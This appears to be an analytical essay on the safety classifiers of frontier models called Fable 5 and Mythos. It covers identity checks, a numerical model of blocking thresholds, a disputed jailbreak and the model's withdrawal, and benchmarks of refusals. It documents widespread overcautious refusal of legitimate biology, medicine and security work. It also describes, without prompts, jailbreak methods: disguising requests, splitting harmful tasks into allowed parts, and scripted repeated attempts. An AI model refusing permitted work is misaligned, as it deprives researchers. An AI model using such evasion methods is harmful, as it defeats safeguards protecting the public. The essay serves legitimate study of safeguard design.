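
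One way to include students is to verify a senior researcher and let that person add others. Anthropic already does this in a discounted plan for scientists, which lets the head of an academic laboratory add its members. That plan did not give access to the blocked areas of biology, but a programme that did could work the same way. It would still leave out students whose institutions do no research in those areas.

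Nationality and location can also exclude people. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations when it launched in September. In the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the reasons for turning an organisation down include its legal environment and the risk that someone could force it to share access. Wybitul notes that some certificates do not exist in every country, and suggests manual approval for researchers who cannot get them.

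### Stolen and misused accounts

A verified account is more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one because the dangerous abilities are already unlocked. Anthropic has therefore required members with Defense Access to use a second login factor and replace their access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, they need a login method that resists phishing and can no longer use long-lived keys. The higher tiers also require company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. The caps of 75 and 25 users limit how many accounts an attacker could steal.

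These rules do not stop a genuine member from misusing the model, because identity is only evidence about intent, and a real virologist can still want to do harm. Feldman and colleagues propose comparing what users do with what they said they would do. If a researcher who declared work on influenza vaccines generates something resembling a viral protein, a reviewer confirms that it fits the declared work and lets the researcher continue. If someone who declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes generates the same thing, the case goes to a closer review. This could reduce false alarms about virologists' ordinary work, but it requires the stored records that some users object to.

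Feldman and colleagues also propose that companies share lists of the people and institutions they have banned, so that someone who loses access to one model cannot move to another. A mistaken ban would then harm an innocent researcher much more, so the right to human review before any suspension, which the proposal also requires, becomes more important.

Governments that want biological weapons are harder to screen out, because they can issue real passports, register real companies and employ qualified scientists. An identity check that costs less than $2 will not stop them, and Wybitul expects such checks mainly to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. The threat from governments may be why Anthropic considers which country an organisation operates in and reviews the most sensitive applications with the US government.

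The verification process does not appear to have had a public test like those for the classifiers. A comparable test would involve submitting applications with forged or borrowed credentials and counting how many Anthropic or OpenAI approved. Without such a count, it is hard to know whether verified users are ten times or a thousand times less likely to be malicious than the public, or whether verification does little to keep out the most capable adversaries.

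## Does a wider safety margin make evasion harder?

Even with identity checks, most people use the public model, including anyone who wants to do harm but can't pass a check. The case for a broad public filter therefore depends on how much harder a wider safety margin is to evade. A simple numerical model provides a first estimate.

### Disguise and the threshold

Suppose a classifier scores requests about biology, and harmless ones score 0 on average and harmful ones 3. (This scale is open-ended, so a score is not a probability.) In each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two-thirds of them within one point of the average. If the average harmful score is m and the threshold is t, then

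share of harmful requests caught = Φ(m − t)

share of harmless requests blocked = 1 − Φ(t)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x.

With a threshold of 1.72, the classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and blocks 4.3% of harmless ones. Attackers then learn to disguise their requests, which lowers every harmful score by 1.5.

| Situation | Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
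|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 1.72 | 90% | 4.3% |
| Disguise, same threshold | 1.72 | 41% | 4.3% |
| Disguise, lower threshold | 0.22 | 90% | 41% |
| Disguise, better classifier | 1.72 | 90% | 4.3% |
| Disguise, very low threshold | −1.59 | 99.9% | 94% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.22 restores the original recall, but the classifier then blocks almost ten times as many harmless questions. The better classifier gives harmful requests an average score of 4.5 before disguise. Disguise lowers that to 3, the ordinary classifier's average before disguise, so the original threshold gives the original recall without blocking more harmless questions than it did originally. Better research improves the trade-off between recall and false positives, while widening the margin only moves the classifier to a different point on it.

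To catch 99.9% of disguised requests, the ordinary classifier has to block 94% of harmless biology questions, which is nearly the same as blocking the whole topic. The better classifier would still block 54% of them at that level of recall, so research lowers the false positive rate but leaves it high.

### Repeated attempts

A company might want such high recall because attackers can try again. In the earlier example, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting past a classifier that catches 90% of attempts. If the classifier catches 99.9%, the chance is about 1%. To have at least an even chance of getting through, an attacker needs seven attempts at the 90% setting and 693 at the 99.9% setting.

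A script can make 693 attempts quickly, so requiring more attempts protects the company mainly if it notices them. Suppose the company closes any account after five blocks in a row. If an attacker with one account starts with five attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41% when the classifier catches 90% of attempts and 0.5% when it catches 99.9%.

However, a wide margin makes this rule hard to use. At the original threshold, a harmless user who asks five biology questions has all five blocked about once in 7 million cases, if the blocks are independent. At a threshold of 0.22, this happens to 1.2% of such users, and at −1.59 it happens to 75%. The −1.59 threshold leaves an attacker the fewest chances, but it blocks harmless users so often that a run of blocks no longer identifies an attacker. The company would need other evidence, such as human review or a second, more precise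 classifier that monitors without blocking.

The newsletter post *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that careful wording might get one forbidden answer out of Fable 5, but that a whole network takeover is much harder to get past the safeguards. Its example is a simulated 32-step attack built by the UK's AI Security Institute. If the classifier checks each step separately and catches 90% of attempts, an attacker needs an average of 320 attempts to finish, 288 of which are blocked. At a 99.9% catch rate, almost 32,000 attempts are blocked.

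These figures hold only if each attempt is independent, which is no longer true once an attacker finds a universal jailbreak. The remaining steps may then pass with few or no blocks, so the time needed to find the first working method matters more than the share of attempts that fail.

### Where the model fails

Under the model's assumptions, disguising a request lowers its score only partly. If an attacker can rewrite a request so that it doesn't look like biology at all, its score falls below those of ordinary biology questions, so even blocking all of biology would not stop it. The company could respond only by blocking other subjects too.

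An attacker can also split a harmful task into parts that are harmless on their own. A broader block helps if those parts still belong to the blocked subject. The testers from Trajectory Labs split a forbidden hacking task into requests that Fable 5.1's rules allow, and a broader rule would have left them fewer such requests to use. But a block on cybersecurity does not cover general programming, which may make up much of the work in an attack.

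A safety margin also relies on less dangerous requests getting lower scores. A classifier that reacts mainly to vocabulary may give a student's question full of technical terms a higher score than a carefully worded request for help with a weapon. Lowering the threshold would then block many more students before it stopped the attacker. In one test, biology safeguards blocked school-level questions more often than questions about virology, the reverse of the order a safety margin needs.

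### Accuracy and robustness in image recognition

Researchers studied a similar conflict earlier in image recognition. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the conflict is unavoidable in some tasks. In their example, a classifier sorts items into two groups using one strong cue and many weak ones. The strong cue is right with probability p, and an adversary cannot change it enough to matter. The weak cues are almost perfect when combined, but an adversary can reverse them all with tiny changes.

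They proved that if a classifier makes mistakes on a share δ of ordinary items, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

If the strong cue is right 95% of the time, a classifier with a 1% error rate on ordinary items is right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. Aiming for the fewest mistakes on ordinary items therefore favours cues that an adversary can manipulate. For a safety classifier, these might include alarming words that an attacker can avoid.

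Later work made the conflict between accuracy and robustness look less fundamental for real images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured several standard image collections and found that pictures of different things were more than twice as far apart as the changes an adversary could make. A classifier can therefore in principle be both accurate and robust on these images, and current classifiers fall short because of how researchers train them.

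Both measures have since improved together on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2017) reported an accuracy of about 87% on unaltered images and 46% under attack. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reported about 94% and 74%. The better classifier in the numerical model represents this kind of improvement.

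The comparison with text is limited because the adversaries in these experiments could change each pixel only slightly, whereas someone writing a jailbreak can change every word. Yang and colleagues' argument also requires the two groups to be clearly separate. That may be true of cooking and nerve agents, and Sharma and colleagues found that teaching a classifier more about harmless chemistry made it harder to evade. But the groups are not separate in dual-use biology when a vaccine researcher and an attacker send the same words.

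### Fable 5's first three days

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a much wider safety margin than in any earlier launch, so its release tested a wide margin in public use. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of testing before the release.

Anthropic had also tested Fable 5 with an automated attacker like the one it later used on Fable 5.1. Such a test reflects repeated attempts better than a fixed list of prompts does. Fable 5 resisted the attacker better than Anthropic's earlier public models did. Most of the tasks were simple, and some only required encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that the attacker completed some of the simple ones.

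The model went on sale on June 9, 2026. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed that week to have broken the model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. The researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported their own bypass to Anthropic.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how that report reached the government. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also stressed that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon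 and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of June 12 differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 down, and did not explain the threat. An official said the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Commerce Department's letter imposing the export controls arrived in the early evening, and by about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

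Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington that weekend. Mythos 5 returned for some US organisations after the government approved its return on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique.

### How serious was the bypass?

Officials saw the report as proof of a threat to national security. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to a Politico account relayed by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the issue serious but easy to resolve. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated, and that the government would not have acted if the company had moved to fix the problem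 or pause access.

Anthropic said the finding was a narrow potential jailbreak. It warned that if the government applied the same standard for withdrawing a model to the whole industry, new releases would essentially halt. Anthropic's later comparison with weaker models supported its view of what the bypass had produced.

Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests. Programmers need a model to repair faulty code and test the repair, and she argues that no company can remove this ability without making the model worse for defence. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the technique easy to use but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed any risk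 from it.

By her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. These tests could show that the classifier had missed something, but they were a poor way to find out whether the technique gave access to Fable's rarest abilities. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers the same tasks, and the company gives no results for harder ones. The officials quoted by Axios and by Herrera and Nolan did not identify anything Fable had done that weaker models could not do.

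An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos. On this view, even harmless output from Fable could be a warning, because the same gap in its safeguards might expose a capability that only Fable has. That is a reasonable argument for further tests, but a weaker one for a withdrawal within hours, before anyone had established how widely the technique worked.

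Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan note that many security experts consider every current model vulnerable to some form of jailbreak and know of no technical fix, so no safety margin would have been wide enough to meet the officials' standard.

The wide margin also helped create the incident, because getting a model to find an ordinary software flaw counts as a bypass only if the company blocks that work. Even such a minor jailbreak can alarm an outsider who knows only that someone got past a very capable model's safeguards.

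Anthropic responded by widening the block, and the new classifier interrupted more routine coding, much as Moussouris had predicted. The day after Fable returned, Moussouris published a post titled *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. Two months later, Fable 5.1 allowed everyone to look for flaws in source code. By then, most of what the Amazon researchers had obtained through a bypass was permitted, although writing exploits was not.

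### A scale for severity

The dispute lasted partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for cybersecurity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | A low score means | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
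| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is public or very easy to find |

The sum gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers cannot lower the result, but they can raise it, for example if the company cannot fix the problem soon or if several jailbreaks are more dangerous together. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

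Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been rated more severe, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would now be rated CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon bypass would also seem to rate CJS-0. The company would therefore have had a clear argument in June if it had used the scale, but this might not have settled the dispute, because reviewers would still have had to decide whether to score only the output in the report or also what the technique might produce on harder targets. Anthropic also has an interest in low scores for jailbreaks of its own models, so it matters who does the scoring.

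As weaker models improve, more of what a company blocks becomes available elsewhere, so a breach becomes less serious. A safety margin justified at launch can therefore become too wide even if the classifier stays the same.

In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. This does not rule out a jailbreak one level lower on the scale, so it is a weaker claim than saying that nobody had found a serious jailbreak.

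### Comparisons with narrower safeguards

If breadth makes evasion harder, Fable 5 should resist attacks better than Claude Opus 4.8, which has a smaller margin. The security group 0DIN tested both models, along with Opus 4.7, against its catalogue of known jailbreaks. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Fable 5 was withdrawn before the tests were finished, so 11 is a minimum. This is roughly what one would expect from a wider margin, but Fable 5 was also a new model, and Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on its safeguards.

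*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, found no such difference. The researchers combined 67 common jailbreak methods into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an expert. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as biology or cybersecurity. Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, or for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

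A smaller margin was apparently enough against common attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, so their results don't show whether a wider margin helps against better attackers. None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them might work.

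Attacks had become harder before Anthropic broadened its biology block. Computer Weekly reports that the time testers at the UK's AI Security Institute needed for a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, although they still broke every system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reports a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months and attributes it to investment in engineering. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

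Since the summer, Anthropic has reduced its blocks with both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 without reporting a loss of robustness. These results suggest that it could replace much of the safety margin it used at launch with better classifiers and narrower rules. They do not show that the margin was useless, because the company changed the model, the classifier and the rules together. According to the Anthropic system card, the model behind Fable 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to go along with misuse and accept unverifiable claims of authorisation, so the classifier has more to catch.

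### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested the same attackers against a broad and a narrow version of one classifier. Several comparisons, including those by 0DIN and FAR.AI, use the same attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also ran four families of automated attack on both models, using 7,826 harmful requests. But these comparisons cannot separate the effect of the classifier's breadth from the effects of other differences between the models.

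The US Commerce Department's testing centre came closer to answering this question when it examined Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the Amazon report, but Anthropic reported only the centre's overall conclusion. Figures for how long testers took to get past each version would have been much more informative.

A proper test would protect the same model with two classifiers of the same size, trained on the same amount of data. One would have rules against the whole subject, and the other would have rules against only its harmful part. Researchers would randomly assign attackers to one classifier and ask them all to get answers to the same dangerous questions. A breach that reached only the safety margin would not count, since the narrow classifier allows that content anyway. A third group could attack the narrow classifier set to a lower blocking threshold, to show whether a rule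 against the whole subject works better than making a precise filter more cautious.

The hours of attacks needed to compare a broad classifier with a narrow one depend on how much breadth helps. Suppose attackers find one universal jailbreak per 100 hours against the narrow version, which is roughly what happened with Anthropic's exchange classifier. If breadth halves that rate, researchers would need about 4,500 hours of attacks on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If breadth cuts the rate tenfold, they would need about 800 hours on each. Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 drew 3,700 hours of attacks in a week.

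Anthropic already has a broad biology classifier for Fable 5, from June, and a narrower one, from August. If skilled attackers needed about as long to get dangerous answers past either one, the extra blocks in June would have added little protection. If the June classifier took them several times longer, that would be evidence that the August update made Fable 5 easier to misuse.

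## What do false positives cost?

Even if the June classifier made Fable 5 harder to misuse, Anthropic still had to weigh that gain against the harm the extra blocks did to legitimate users. The company's average of less than 5% of sessions leaves out much of that harm, but outside testers have measured some of it.

### Giraffes, mixtures and muscle

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test from June 2026. An unnamed tester put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, the first 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, an exam-style test. The tester sent each question separately, with an instruction to reply with only a letter. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all the same questions when asked in the same way, so the blocks on Fable 5 must have come from its safeguards.

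| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes, one about how many phases can coexist in a three-component mixture, and one about how quickly muscles replenish an energy store after hard exercise.

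The total of 43 blocks, or 36%, means little because it depends on how many biology subjects the tester chose. School biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, but with only 15 questions in each subject, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the classifier treated the two identically. A block on a whole topic should treat them roughly the same. No computer security questions were blocked, but the true rate could be as high as 20%, and the questions tested knowledge, whereas Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards mostly concern practical work. The test covered one version of the classifier, which Anthropic replaced in August.

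### Why one score collapsed and another barely moved

Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, also found refusals concentrated in biology and cybersecurity. According to its *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the model refused so many questions related to these fields that the company ran it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a second set of scores, in which every refusal counted as a failure. Vals AI repeated the exercise for the September model in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

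| Test | Model | Fallback answers counted | Fallback answers scored as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Vals Index | Fable 5.1 | 67.87% | 66.85% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
| SRE Bench | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% |

Each fall equals the share of tasks that Fable refused multiplied by the success rate of the fallback, Opus, on those tasks. If Opus answered about 93% of its GPQA Diamond questions correctly, a fall of 37.6 points means Fable refused about 40% of the test. If Opus succeeded on about 75% of its Vals Index tasks, a fall of 0.22 points means Fable refused about 0.3% of them. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The Vals Index combines tests of economically useful work, and evidently very little of that work touches a blocked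 subject. A chemist using Fable in June would have been refused far more often than an accountant.

SRE Bench is named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. Fable 5.1 needed a fallback on 195 of the benchmark's 262 tasks, even though Anthropic had just narrowed the cybersecurity safeguards.

### Measuring both kinds of error

Harmless questions alone can't show whether the blocks bought any safety. For that, a test also needs requests that a model should refuse.

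*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models from ten developers on 542 prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. Models should refuse 398 of the prompts when they come from the general public. Of these, 249 concern catastrophic harm and 149 concern dual-use research that Marshall and colleagues would open to verified scientists. The other 144 are harmless, though many come close to a risky subject. Each model received each prompt ten times, and three smaller models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. Wrong answers still counted as answers, so the scores measure willingness to help, not how useful the help would be.

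Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model, refused 96.4% of the high-risk prompts and 23.7% of the harmless ones. Opus 4.8, the newest Claude model in the study, refused about 95% of the high-risk prompts and was among a group of Claude models that refused roughly 11% to 14% of the harmless ones. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but many of them answered nearly everything else too. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the high-risk prompts.

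The strict models made most of their mistakes on harmless questions close to dangerous subjects. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by the organisation behind the benchmark, treats these as errors of judgement that a better definition of the boundary could fix. A deliberate safety margin would produce the same mistakes, and the cause can't be determined from the scores.

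Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best evidence that false positives are avoidable. Between May and July 2026, its refusal rate on high-risk prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, and by July nearly all of those refusals came from a filter outside the model. The share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. But 73.5% is far below the rate for the strictest Claude models, and no model in the study scored above 90% on both high-risk and harmless prompts. The first improvements in safety may add very few false positives, and the last improvements may add most of them.

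These scores also go out of date quickly. Over the same few weeks, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on high-risk prompts fell from 67% to 52%, and Grok 4.20's fell from 80% to 68%. The scores depend on the grading as well. GPT-OSS-120B refused 47% of the high-risk prompts in SecureBio's run, but 61% when another developer ran the benchmark with different graders and settings.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions that differed only in the target. The target was an ordinary human protein in the first version, a protein from a serious pathogen in the second, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen in the third. Nineteen models attempted every version five times.

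| Model | Refused: human protein | Refused: serious pathogen | Refused: toxin or regulated pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |

Refusals of work on ordinary human proteins more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the stricter model was no better at detecting dual-use requests. That is correct for openly worded requests, but Opus 4.6 already refused all of them, so the test could not have shown an improvement. The test also included no disguised requests, which are the main reason for a safety margin. It is also unclear whether a model should refuse 100% of the openly worded requests, because the third version of the requests still described legitimate research,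 such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin.

Grok 4.20 distinguished risky tasks from ordinary ones better than any other model tested. It refused 81.7% of the riskiest tasks and only 3% of the ordinary ones, so a system can refuse most openly risky requests without refusing many harmless ones.

### Dangers that the wording does not reveal

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing disguise. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional ones with a hidden hazard. The fictional requests look ordinary, and only analysis of an attached file reveals the danger. The researchers ran ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, most of them in two harnesses (the software that lets a model open files and run commands). Each of the 16 resulting combinations attempted every task three times.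 The newest models were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the study did not cover Fable 5.

The 16 systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a hidden hazard, and nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model examined the data. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

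The design explains part of this result. The routine tasks are full of words such as "pathogen", while the hidden-hazard tasks were written to avoid obvious warning signs. A filter that reads only the request was bound to do badly, and the gap would probably shrink or reverse with openly dangerous requests. Wintermute and colleagues also do not regard the routine tasks as perfectly safe. They describe them as work that scientific journals already publish, so a filter that refuses them applies a stricter standard than the journals do.

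Systems that refused more routine tasks in this test also refused more hidden-hazard tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 16, so breadth did add some safety. But it came with very many false positives, and refusing 74% of tasks at random would have stopped more hidden hazards than any of the 16 systems did. These filters seem to have reacted to the vocabulary of dangerous biology, which virologists need for legitimate work and careful adversaries can avoid.

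Blocking all of biology would have caught more hazards, but it would also have refused nearly all the routine work, because both sets of tasks are plainly biology. The worst filter may be one in between, which is broad enough to stop much ordinary research but still misses anyone who chooses words carefully.

Freely available classifiers did no better. For *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, a biology software company, tested six of them on 73 tasks from the benchmark it co-developed, with the data files pasted into the request. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of the threats but also blocked 55% of the legitimate research. Mistral's Shieldstral gave legitimate tasks a higher average danger score (0.072) than threats (0.005). Five of the six blocked a project on a gene drive against malaria, which suggests that naming a disease was enough to trigger a block.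 These general-purpose filters check only the input, so their results don't show how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards work.

The three benchmarks are good evidence that a company can refuse openly dangerous requests with few false positives. They are much weaker evidence about how much a broader classifier helps against a persistent attacker, because none of them lets an attacker see a refusal and try again.

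### Who goes without

False positives hurt biologists the most. On the day Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026, LatchBio ran the model 10,552 times on its own benchmarks. The model refused every long-horizon task and nearly every task on biosecurity and therapeutics, and on one therapeutics benchmark it answered 7 tasks out of 100. It almost always refused work on how pathogens escape immunity or resist drugs, which Anthropic blocks on purpose. It also refused to interpret human genome data, for example to predict how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug, although the danger there is much harder to see. It never refused tasks about zebrafish or mice, and it seldom refused to write the code for an analysis.

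Some of these refusals depended on the software around the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of tasks in Claude Code and 49.3% in another harness, Pi. A laboratory's choice of harness could therefore nearly triple its refusal rate, even if it chose the harness for other reasons.

*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) argues that filters of this kind let a few companies decide which sciences may use the best models, and that only large corporations get unfiltered access. The second claim is too strong for cybersecurity, where individuals can apply for lighter safeguards, but closer to the truth in biology, where the verification programmes have mainly served institutions.

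The evidence on how false positives affect patients is indirect. In the June test, the classifier blocked eight of 15 questions on college medicine. That version presumably also blocked questions about symptoms and laboratory results, since the August update was meant to let them through. No published account appears to describe a patient harmed by a block.

Individual cases show that security staff do get blocked. They include the engineer who turned to GLM 5.3 and the user who could not get help with a malicious installation script. These cases don't show how often this happens, because people who blog about a block are not a representative sample. The SRE Bench result suggests that in some jobs, blocks were still occurring on most tasks in September.

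The clearest documented obstacle to AI safety research comes from the biology filters, rather than the restrictions on frontier model development that safety researchers had feared. In a second version of their test, Wintermute and colleagues asked the models only to judge whether each task was safe to carry out, as a safety reviewer would. With GPT-5.5 in the Pi harness, the filter still blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could answer. The restrictions on model development look narrower in practice. They allow at least some of this work, since Fable 5.1 came first on Vals AI's benchmark of autonomous research on language models.

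### Evaluators who could not test the model

The safeguards made it difficult for independent testers to check how capable Fable 5 was. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and published a blended score. Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, reported refusals on about 35% of its tasks. Claude Code noted each switch to Opus in a separate log, not in the answer, so the Agents' Last Exam testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work.

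ARC Prize, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, did not run its verified tests because it objected to Anthropic's 30-day storage rule, which would have exposed its secret questions. This problem came from the safeguards, though not from false positives.

Anthropic tested its own model, Fable 5.1, with safeguards on. When the safeguards intervened, the task scored zero on one computer-use test, and an Opus model finished the task on most other tests. Anthropic says this probably lowered the scores.

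Refusals can also hide the abilities that safety testers most need to see. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, OpenAI had switched off its biology filters, but the model's training still made it refuse so many protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. SecureBio also tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without trained refusals, which scored higher than any other model it had tested at evading the screening of DNA orders. The version with trained refusals refused that task outright. Developers can therefore avoid this problem for selected evaluators by giving them a model without trained refusals, but the problem remains for everyone else who tests models, including customers deciding which one to buy.

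### A weaker answer or no answer

How much a block harms the user depends on what they get instead. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with Opus answering the refused questions. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's own score on that test as 94%. Falling back to Opus therefore lowered the score by less than one point, while refusing outright lowered it by about 38. The test makes fallback look better than it is, though, because the best models now answer nearly all the questions correctly, so swapping one for another barely changes the score.

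The measured loss is larger on harder work. Fable's classifiers block ProgramBench, a programming test on which Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93% and Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88%, depending on the settings. Falling back to Opus there lowers the score by about five points. On Agents' Last Exam, the success rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), and the fallback models helped solve 32 of the other 195 (16%). In the last two comparisons, the blocked tasks may have been harder, so the gaps are not a clean measure of what users lost.

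Falling back to a weaker model can also do damage that a refusal cannot, because a biologist may publish a plausible but mistaken analysis without realizing that anything is wrong. LatchBio found tasks on which Opus 5 made statistical mistakes that Fable 5.1 avoided. In one, several samples came from the same people at different times, but Opus 5 treated them as independent and got the wrong answer. LatchBio chose these examples from the minority of tasks that Fable 5.1 did not refuse, and it did not try to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

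Without a fallback, a block in the middle of a long job can waste the work already done. Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals in LatchBio's tests came after the analysis had begun, typically after four commands and about 1,900 tokens of output. In the June test of 120 questions, each block returned an error message with no fallback answer. The tester warned that one such error could stop a larger job involving several agents working together. A programmer can prevent much of this by turning on fallback, so some of the worst losses come from default settings rather than the classifier.

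For most people who ask an occasional question in Anthropic's apps, a false positive means a notice on the screen and a slightly worse answer. People doing difficult work in a blocked field lose much more, because they benefit most from the stronger model and are blocked most often.

### Where blocked users go

A blocked user can switch to one of many models with fewer safeguards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, gives BioTIER results for 13 models that anyone can download and run. They answered between 97.2% and 100% of the harmless prompts. Three, including Reflection's Beam, refused more than 60% of the high-risk prompts, and the other ten refused 35.9% or less. All 13 are more likely than Fable to answer a biologist's harmless question.

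It is well established that people could switch to another model after a block, and the engineer who moved to GLM 5.3 is a documented case, but the claim that many do is conjecture. No company appears to have published figures on how many users leave after a block, where they go or whether they come back.

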